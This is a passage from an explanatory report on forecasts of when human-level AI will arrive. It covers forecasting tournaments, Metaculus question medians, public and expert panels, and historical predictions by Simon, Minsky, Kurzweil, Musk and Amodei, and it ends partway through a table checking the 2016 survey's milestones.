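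The 2026 AGI question avoids the main mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answer is still a forecast of what a group of people will say.

### The tournament that also arrived at 2060

Four years earlier the institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams, wrote up their arguments and tried to persuade one another. For distant events, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

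*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. The group stopped updating its forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The agreement with the researcher surveys is mostly a coincidence, because a system could meet the definition of "advanced AI" and still be far from replacing every worker. The definition required a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), answer questions across expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play.

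In a follow-up survey, the organisers described AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and asked how likely it was by 2070. The superforecasters' median answer was 13%. They had also given a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 42% by 2070, about three times their direct estimate.

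Hadshar found that the direct questions generally gave later dates and that forecasters' views appeared inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072. Their answers still depended on the wording of the question, despite months of discussion and financial incentives.

Unlike the researcher surveys, the tournament kept a record of forecasters' reasons. In their arguments for later dates, teams wrote that scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) might not hold, in which case AI would need new breakthroughs. The forecasters who gave 2060 had therefore already discussed the central premise of the research bottleneck argument.

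### Metaculus and its moving medians

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can make a forecast and revise it later. It has two long-running questions about AGI, each with close to 2,000 forecasters. The requirements listed in each question matter more than its title.

The "weakly general" question requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn the Atari game used in the tournament. A typical college-educated person could do each of these.

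The question about the first "general" system sets a much harder test. The requirements listed in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page, include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembling a model car, answering questions across many fields, and writing programs at the level of a job interview. Because of the model car, slow progress in robotics could delay this milestone even if AI had mastered every kind of office work. But the question does not require AI to do all jobs, or to do them cheaply, so it too is a lower bar than HLMI.

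The medians below come from copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and from later copies of the platform's question lists.

| Date of the copy | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
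| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved almost 14 months later while 11 months passed, so the milestone stayed about two years away. By autumn 2026, forecasters had moved that date ten months earlier and the date for general AI more than two years earlier. They had also become more certain. The middle half of their forecast for general AI ran from March 2029 to June 2041 in June 2026, and from March 2028 to October 2036 by autumn.

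These swings look small compared with the change since 2020. The median forecast for general AI was then 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Forecasters who could foresee a change in their median would make it at once, so a shift as large as the one between 2020 and 2026 means they either learned a great deal or started out badly wrong.

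The platform's dates don't always fit together either. Another question is how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median answer in autumn 2026 was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, though, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question.

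The year by which the panel overall gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving is about 28 years later than Metaculus's. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since Metaculus's four tests are easier to pass than the panel's standard of beating top professionals in every desk job. The participants may also explain part of it. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and Bouchard considers them unusually optimistic about AI capabilities. Neither group has answered the other's question, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown.

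### What the public expects

In Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, people outside the field gave a median year of 2039 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, more than twenty years earlier than the specialists did. They were volunteers, not a representative sample of the public.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, the public's median forecast pointed to less progress than the experts' on 71% of questions and to more on 21%. For example, experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%.

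The groups' dates differ most on the time horizon, a measure used by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median superforecaster chose 2028 as the year AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while the median expert chose 2030 and the public chose 2037. The institute has published no AGI date for its public sample.

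Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, while the public's expectations hardly changed. Panelists rated that impact on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expected level rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

On at least one question, however, the public expected faster change than the experts and superforecasters did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The panel forecast when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The public gave this an even chance of happening by the end of 2031, a year earlier than the experts and two years earlier than the superforecasters.

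Walsh asked volunteers about a broad milestone, while the institute mostly asks a weighted sample about specific quantities, so these results don't show that the public has become more sceptical since 2017. People may readily imagine a machine that matches humans within twenty years and still expect only modest growth in a number they have just been shown. Experts have also moved their dates earlier since 2017, which would reverse some of the old gap even if public opinion had stayed the same.

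### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The AI Digest website collected forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
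| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

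The forecasters did well on the benchmarks. They were nearly exact on two, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date, but their forecast would probably have been far too low even with a correct one. They also expected the public to be much more worried about AI than it was.

Forecasters who were less enthusiastic about AI made larger errors, nearly always by underestimating its progress. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI measures, and AI experts had given it 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International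 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and they expected at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was. Their underestimates of AI therefore did not come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

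Panelists in late 2025 made the same error. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still too low, but a difference of only a few problems accounts for the five-year error.

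The May 2026 results suggest that forecasters still underestimate how fast AI is improving. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the public predicted 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their outlook most. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions and panels differed between the two years. Still, the shift is what we would expect if superforecasters had noticed their own mistakes.

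### Why this record says little about 2060

After years of underestimates, it would be reasonable to bring the long-range dates forward if HLMI were simply a very high benchmark score, but the main dispute is about whether it is.

Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They may still expect benchmark scores to rise equally fast, because someone with Erdil's view can predict rapid gains and think that the tests leave out much of what human workers do. In the 2025 results, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of good benchmark forecasts could not show which group was right about HLMI.

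In the 2022 tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The comparison covered catastrophes, not AGI dates, but it removes the simplest reason for trusting the most accurate forecasters' AGI dates over other people's.

Simple rules also did surprisingly well. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

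Forecasters can predict next year's test score by extending a trend. To predict HLMI, they must also decide where on the trend the milestone lies, and according to the research bottleneck argument, the current trend will not reach it. Accurate forecasts over a few years of rising scores cannot show whether that argument is right, but they do count against critics who expected scores to stall.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.

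## Dates named by prominent technologists, from Herbert Simon to Elon Musk

The most quoted predictions about AI come from individuals. Some of the predicted dates passed decades ago, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Several of these predictions are weaker than their reputation, and a journalist may have invented one.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could do only a small part of human work in either year.

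In the less well-known rest of the passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, solving loosely defined problems and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

That context does not make the forecast correct, though. Under comparative advantage, people can keep some jobs even when machines are better at all of them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her assistant may still leave the typing to him. Simon picked out kinds of work that have been hard to automate, but he thought machines would be technically capable of doing them within twenty years and that only economics would keep people in those jobs.

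Simon had been bolder about details in a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), he said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for that, but he expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

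In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. The milestones differ, but the predicted date was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

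Good believed the main problem was discovering how to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that progress after that would be mostly a matter of expense. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of a baby Isaac Newton only slightly more than that.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, owes his reputation for wild optimism largely to a 1970 article in Life magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. No such machine existed by 1978, but Minsky may never have made the prediction. He wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared and later called the quotation "made up".

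Darrach was careless. Muehlhauser found that he misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as fit to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's own published forecasts were milder, but they also failed. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, which ended in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so this should have happened by the late 1990s.

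### What the early forecasters missed

The founders of AI believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find them by studying chess as well as by studying anything else. Many also expected to learn how people think within years. Neither belief held up. By the 1970s, researchers had programs that worked on carefully simplified problems but failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively with the size of the problem. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that general intelligence had seemed close when he visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, but that when he joined it a few years later, the same methods did not seem to work on anything more complicated.

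Some of their contemporaries foresaw the difficulty. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that a computer could imitate any process that someone could describe exactly, but that nobody could describe the brain that way. He listed pattern recognition, judgement and insight among the things that were unusually hard for computers. He said that handling them efficiently might require a new kind of machine in which groups of components shared each function, a description that fits today's neural networks fairly well. He warned that the design of such a machine might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

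The press reported the problem too. Burck's (1964) Fortune article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, described the "colossal job" that remained and cited two MIT researchers on how people pick the relevant patterns out of a mass of data. A year later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of the day. Muehlhauser, who had expected it to be poor, concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

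The forecasts failed and critics had named missing ideas in advance, which supports the research bottleneck argument. But the forecasters were also far short of computing power. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Shannon made a similar mistake in thinking that the hardware would probably be ready if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years.

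A researcher who had found the right ideas in 1965 would therefore have had no adequate computer to run them on. The early failures had at least two causes, and nobody can tell from the missed dates alone how much of the delay each one caused.

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, changed his mind about when a fully intelligent machine would arrive and what it would require. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the project began in 1963 with the goal of building one in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years" and needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

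### The poll of 1972

Most early AI scientists never published a date, and those who did may not have been typical. The best evidence about the others is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

Muehlhauser reads the results as showing that 27% of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, say that the majority expected it to take 50 years or more.

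The two accounts differ over what the middle group meant. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the poll seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. She takes the median answer to be fifty years, or 2022.

Most of these predictions can now be judged. Those who said 20 years or less were wrong by 1992. Those who said 50 were too early, but perhaps not by much, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a minority of researchers now say AGI exists. The largest group, the 42% who said more than 50 years, was right.

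It is a myth that AI researchers have always put human-level AI twenty years away. The median wait predicted in the 1972 poll was slightly longer than the 45 years that researchers gave in 2016. That poll collected about sixty predictions, while Grace found only eleven others from before 1980 in the standard collection, and those eleven were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the hardware curve

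After the disappointments of the early 1970s, researchers rarely put dates on human-level AI. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. Muehlhauser counts three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extended the trend in computing power to the point where computers would match the brain's estimated power.

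Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the same trend in a talk at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He knew that enthusiasts had been giving the same thirty-year estimate for three decades, so he added dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

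The thirty years ended in 2023, and the later limit is still four years off. Vinge's milestone is broader than the surveys'. He also counted large computer networks that "wake up" with their users, people linked closely enough to computers to be called superhuman, and biologically improved people. In 1993 he already thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. A generous judge might accept that something of this kind had met his milestone by 2030, even if machines could not replace human workers.

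Vinge expected trouble with software, including "lots of false starts", and thought self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was well beyond the power of the brain. He also said the singularity might never come if hardware progress levelled off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer manage the complexity of new designs. Computing power has kept getting cheaper, so this evidence against his forecast has not appeared.

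Its weakest point was the uncertainty about the brain's computing power. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for today, it would close the first gap in 17 years, in 2009, and the second in 57, in 2049. The majority at the workshop expected a wait of ten to forty years.

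The inventor Ray Kurzweil has relied on this trend longer than anyone else now making forecasts, and has changed his dates less. He predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and he places the singularity in 2045. According to a 2024 profile in TIME, by the singularity he means the point when people merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces and become much smarter. The 2045 date is for a different event from HLMI, since machines could outperform people at every task without anyone merging with them.

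According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, an account of an interview with him, Kurzweil calculates that the computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar buys has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in roughly 85 years, or one every eighteen months. He told Science Friday, a US radio programme, that the growth forms "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", through relays, transistors and integrated circuits.

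Kurzweil's trend line is impressive, but it shows only how much computing people will be able to afford in 2029. Predicting human-level AI from it requires assuming that enough computing power produces intelligence, or at least that researchers will have found the necessary methods by then. The line also leaves out higher spending and better algorithms, which bring the growth in effective compute to about tenfold a year. If compute were all that mattered, growth that fast should have made Kurzweil's date much earlier.

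Ray Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date for AGI. When Science Friday asked about it after his 2024 book came out, he said AGI would probably arrive sooner but that he saw no reason to change his prediction. More recently, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he contrasted his date with Musk's 2026 and said that people "really won't be convinced" that early.

Kurzweil has been more consistent about the year 2029 than about what he expects to happen then. He has described the milestone as AI passing the Turing test, but he now also defines AGI as the ability to do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time, which is far harder. A system could pass the Turing test years before it meets that definition, so it would be worth settling now which of the two the forecast depends on.

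His confidence also comes from his record. By his own scoring, 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. Even if that figure is accurate, success at predicting consumer technologies is no better a guide to human-level AI than success at predicting benchmark scores.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, first gave a date in reply to the survey behind the "by 2060" headlines. The Free Press Journal (2026) collected his later statements, and NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) reports his remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

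| Statement | Whom or what AI would surpass | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Humans, at everything | Around 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| 2024 | Any individual human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| 2024 | All humans combined | Within five years | Open |
| January 2026 | Any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| January 2026 | All humans combined | 2030 or 2031 | Open |
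| September 2026 | "All fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

Only one of these dates, the end of 2025, has passed. That forecast failed by Musk's own account, since three weeks into 2026 he was still saying "we might have" AI smarter than any human by the end of that year.

Musk's timeline shrank by at least five years between 2017 and 2024. Since then, he has moved his date for AI smarter than any human from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027, and his date for AI smarter than everyone combined from about 2029 to 2030 or 2031. Both milestones have stayed about the same distance away, so the Free Press Journal's statement that his timeline "keeps shrinking" is true only of the earlier period.

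None of the later statements describes HLMI. "Smarter than any human" leaves out physical work, and Musk gave no test for it. Outscoring every person on every written examination might be enough for an AI system to qualify, or it might have to out-think a great physicist in her own speciality.

The September forecast is even vaguer. Musk was replying to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued in 2021 that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within ten to twenty years. Musk called that "conservative" and wrote that AI would "beat all fields". He may have meant all human occupations, only the sciences, or even something close to Chollet's point, which was that scientists would depend on computing, not that machines would replace them.

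Musk's oldest forecast has held up best. In 2017 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence between 2030 and 2040, more than twenty years before the date in the survey he was responding to. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance by 2042, two years after the end of his range. By then Musk had replaced that forecast with a much earlier one, which proved wrong.

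### Amodei's date and a reply to it

*AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 blog post from Second Thoughts, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that if you "just eyeball the rate" at which AI is improving, you would think AGI will arrive "by 2026 or 2027". AGI here loosely means AI that can do anything people can do.

Quoting only "2026 or 2027" misstates Amodei's view. He went on to say that the most likely outcome was a mild delay of unknown length, so his central estimate was somewhat later than 2027. He also said that "we are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers", which directly answers the research bottleneck argument. He claimed that few of the remaining problems looked likely to stop progress in the next few years, not that researchers had solved every problem.

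The blog Second Thoughts compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. It accepts that AI is improving very fast but argues that speed alone cannot give an arrival date, because nobody knows the distance. People mostly test AI on tasks that are easy to set and mark, such as passing the bar exam, rather than on practising law or running a classroom. Obstacles in the untested work may stay hidden until AI systems are good enough to attempt it, so on this view a shortage of convincing blockers may only mean that nobody has got far enough to find them.

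One reader objected that some of the blog's examples are not limits of intelligence. An AI system cannot diagnose an underperforming team's problems if it has never seen the team's messages, but a company could give it access. The objection matters for forecast dates because an employer can remove such an obstacle without waiting for a discovery. It doesn't apply to every example, since access to more documents will not by itself enable a model to write a tightly plotted novel.

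That same year, Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of present methods, said human-level AI could take up to a decade, and possibly much longer. If it took a decade, his date and Amodei's would be about seven years apart, and both would fall before 2042, the date surveyed researchers gave for the stricter milestone of HLMI. Public arguments between optimists and sceptics can make their dates sound further apart than they are.

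### Ninety-five predictions compared

Famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the ones that were bold or embarrassing. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to look at all AI predictions, not just the famous ones. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the future of AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

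Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. He left the dates for partial AI and superintelligent AI unchanged, because there were about as many predictions of one as of the other. He then calculated the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave.

Forecasts made at about the same time often differed by fifty years, so most of them must be wrong. Many also put AI 16 to 25 years away: 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). A date in that range is soon enough to make the work sound important, but nobody will check it during the forecaster's career.

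Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence of bias, and part of it has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always see a 50% chance of it arriving within twenty years, whether they make the forecast in 1970 or 2010. But decades without success should lead that person to lower the 3.4% estimate and forecast a later date.

The study also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke has little support.

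Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts did no better than anyone else, or at least that their predictions looked the same. Sarma and colleagues were still citing this in 2026, but it rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column for who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which meant that the prediction relied on expert judgement instead of a model or an argument. This the comparison counted experts who gave reasons as non-experts and journalists who quoted experts as experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there had been an error.

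Armstrong then divided the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked specifically on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Armstrong says the data are sparse, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found a similar difference when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Attendees at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees at the two general conferences.

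That still does not show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who expect early success may be more willing to devote a career to it.

The collection is also lopsided. Muehlhauser examined an edited version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one writer's interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the forecasts had links to the futurist circle. Machine-learning researchers might have found a rather different set of dates.

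The study also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest and found them much alike, which suggested that newer forecasts shared the old errors. But 15 is a small sample, and only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes more carefully that wide disagreement proves many individual dates wrong, but that the whole spread of dates may still be informative.

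Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress by insight. This distinction is the most useful part of their study for judging the bottleneck argument, and it does not depend on their data. People can estimate grind fairly well, as when managers predict how long a video game will take to make, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasts that AI will come when computers match the brain treat the whole problem as grind, and the study found that few of them gave any reason to think no insight was needed.

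### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

People who raise money for AI have long had a reason to give early dates. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Musk's interest is more obvious. In the Davos session where he forecast AI smarter than any human, he also said he expected to sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

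A financial interest like this suggests that a date is more likely to be too early than too late, but it doesn't show by how much, so there is no correct number of years to add. People can also name early dates without a financial motive. Good and Vinge had no AI products to sell, and the conference attendees in 2018 were answering a survey that few investors would read.

The case for listening to insiders is that they sometimes know about an advance before anyone else. Second Thoughts gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that could sustain long chains of reasoning. That ability came from a new training method, not from greater scale. Rumours about the method had circulated under code names well before the release, and someone at OpenAI in 2023 had better grounds than an outsider to expect AI reasoning to improve soon. Such knowledge helps with forecasts for the next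 year or two, but much less with problems that no laboratory has solved.

Inside knowledge also helps only if the forecaster uses it. Amodei cited the visible rate of improvement, and Musk cited "the rate at which AI is progressing". Outsiders can judge that evidence themselves, so the speaker's position adds little to it.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a non-expert's prediction by imagining that someone else had written it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett, and asking whether it would be just as convincing. The test also works for technologists. Under another name, Kurzweil's forecast would still rest on a hardware curve and the unproved assumption that intelligence follows from computing power. Amodei's would still describe a trend with an unknown distance left to go. Musk's post of September 2026 would give a date but no argument for it.

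Experts in building AI are not necessarily good at predicting when it will arrive. At the 1961 discussion where Shannon spoke, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, had a better sense of the timing than McCarthy or Minsky. When both men pressed him to be more optimistic, he replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and asked, "Will I live so long?"

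Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI almost never get such quick feedback. Musk is an exception, because one of his deadlines was short enough to pass while he was still making forecasts. Within a month of missing it, he set another, one or two years later.

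## Past obstacles checked: which fell early and which fell late

Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that is still 35 years away, but they also forecast dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and winning a mathematics competition. Ten years later, enough of those dates have passed to check whether known obstacles delay AI as much as experts expect.

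The survey team based several milestones on weaknesses of AI at the time. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives their full wording. One is to recognise an animal such as a platypus in nature photographs after seeing a single labelled picture, whereas neural networks often needed hundreds. Another is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played, rather than the hundred million AlphaGo used. Critics who make the research bottleneck argument still cite gaps of this kind.

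A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in under a year, whether or not it chose to try. A public result can therefore show that a milestone is feasible, but a milestone may also be feasible without one.

### The first scoring, in 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 of the survey's milestones six and a half years later. He judged that ten had been met, compared with the roughly nine that the experts had expected by then. He counted only results that laboratories had made public, and was 90% confident that the true number of milestones met was between 7 and 15.

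He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19, or 0.21 in a corrected version of the post that changed the verdicts on StarCraft and one other milestone. In the corrected version, their score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26) or closer by the same factor (0.29).

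So the experts had the overall pace about right. At least as many milestones arrived as they expected, and fewer should have arrived if they had routinely overlooked obstacles.

The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have matched the experts' score of about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69, where lower is better). The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because nobody knew the total in advance and Levermore's method rounded their probabilities down. They did somewhat better than chance at ordering the milestones, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among them. According to Levermore, AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

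### Eleven milestones in late 2026

More evidence has appeared since then, mainly in mathematics. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes the company's own theorem-proving system. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a rival system, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on research-level problems. For games, *atari early* (Grace, 2020) applies the survey's exact wording to several results.

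In the table, "unclear" means that a result meets part of the wording or that the wording is ambiguous. "Not shown" means that no well-known public result meets the wording.

| Milestone | 50% year given in 2016 | Position in October 2026 | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2019 | Missed its date; unclear now | Grace |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Unclear, probably met in 2019 | Grace |
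| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | Missed its date; not shown | Levermore, on robotics up to 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | Not shown | Grace, up to 2020 |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | Probably met | Organisers of the WMT contest |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Not shown | Levermore, on robotics up to 2023 |
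| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Probably met in 2020 | Grace |
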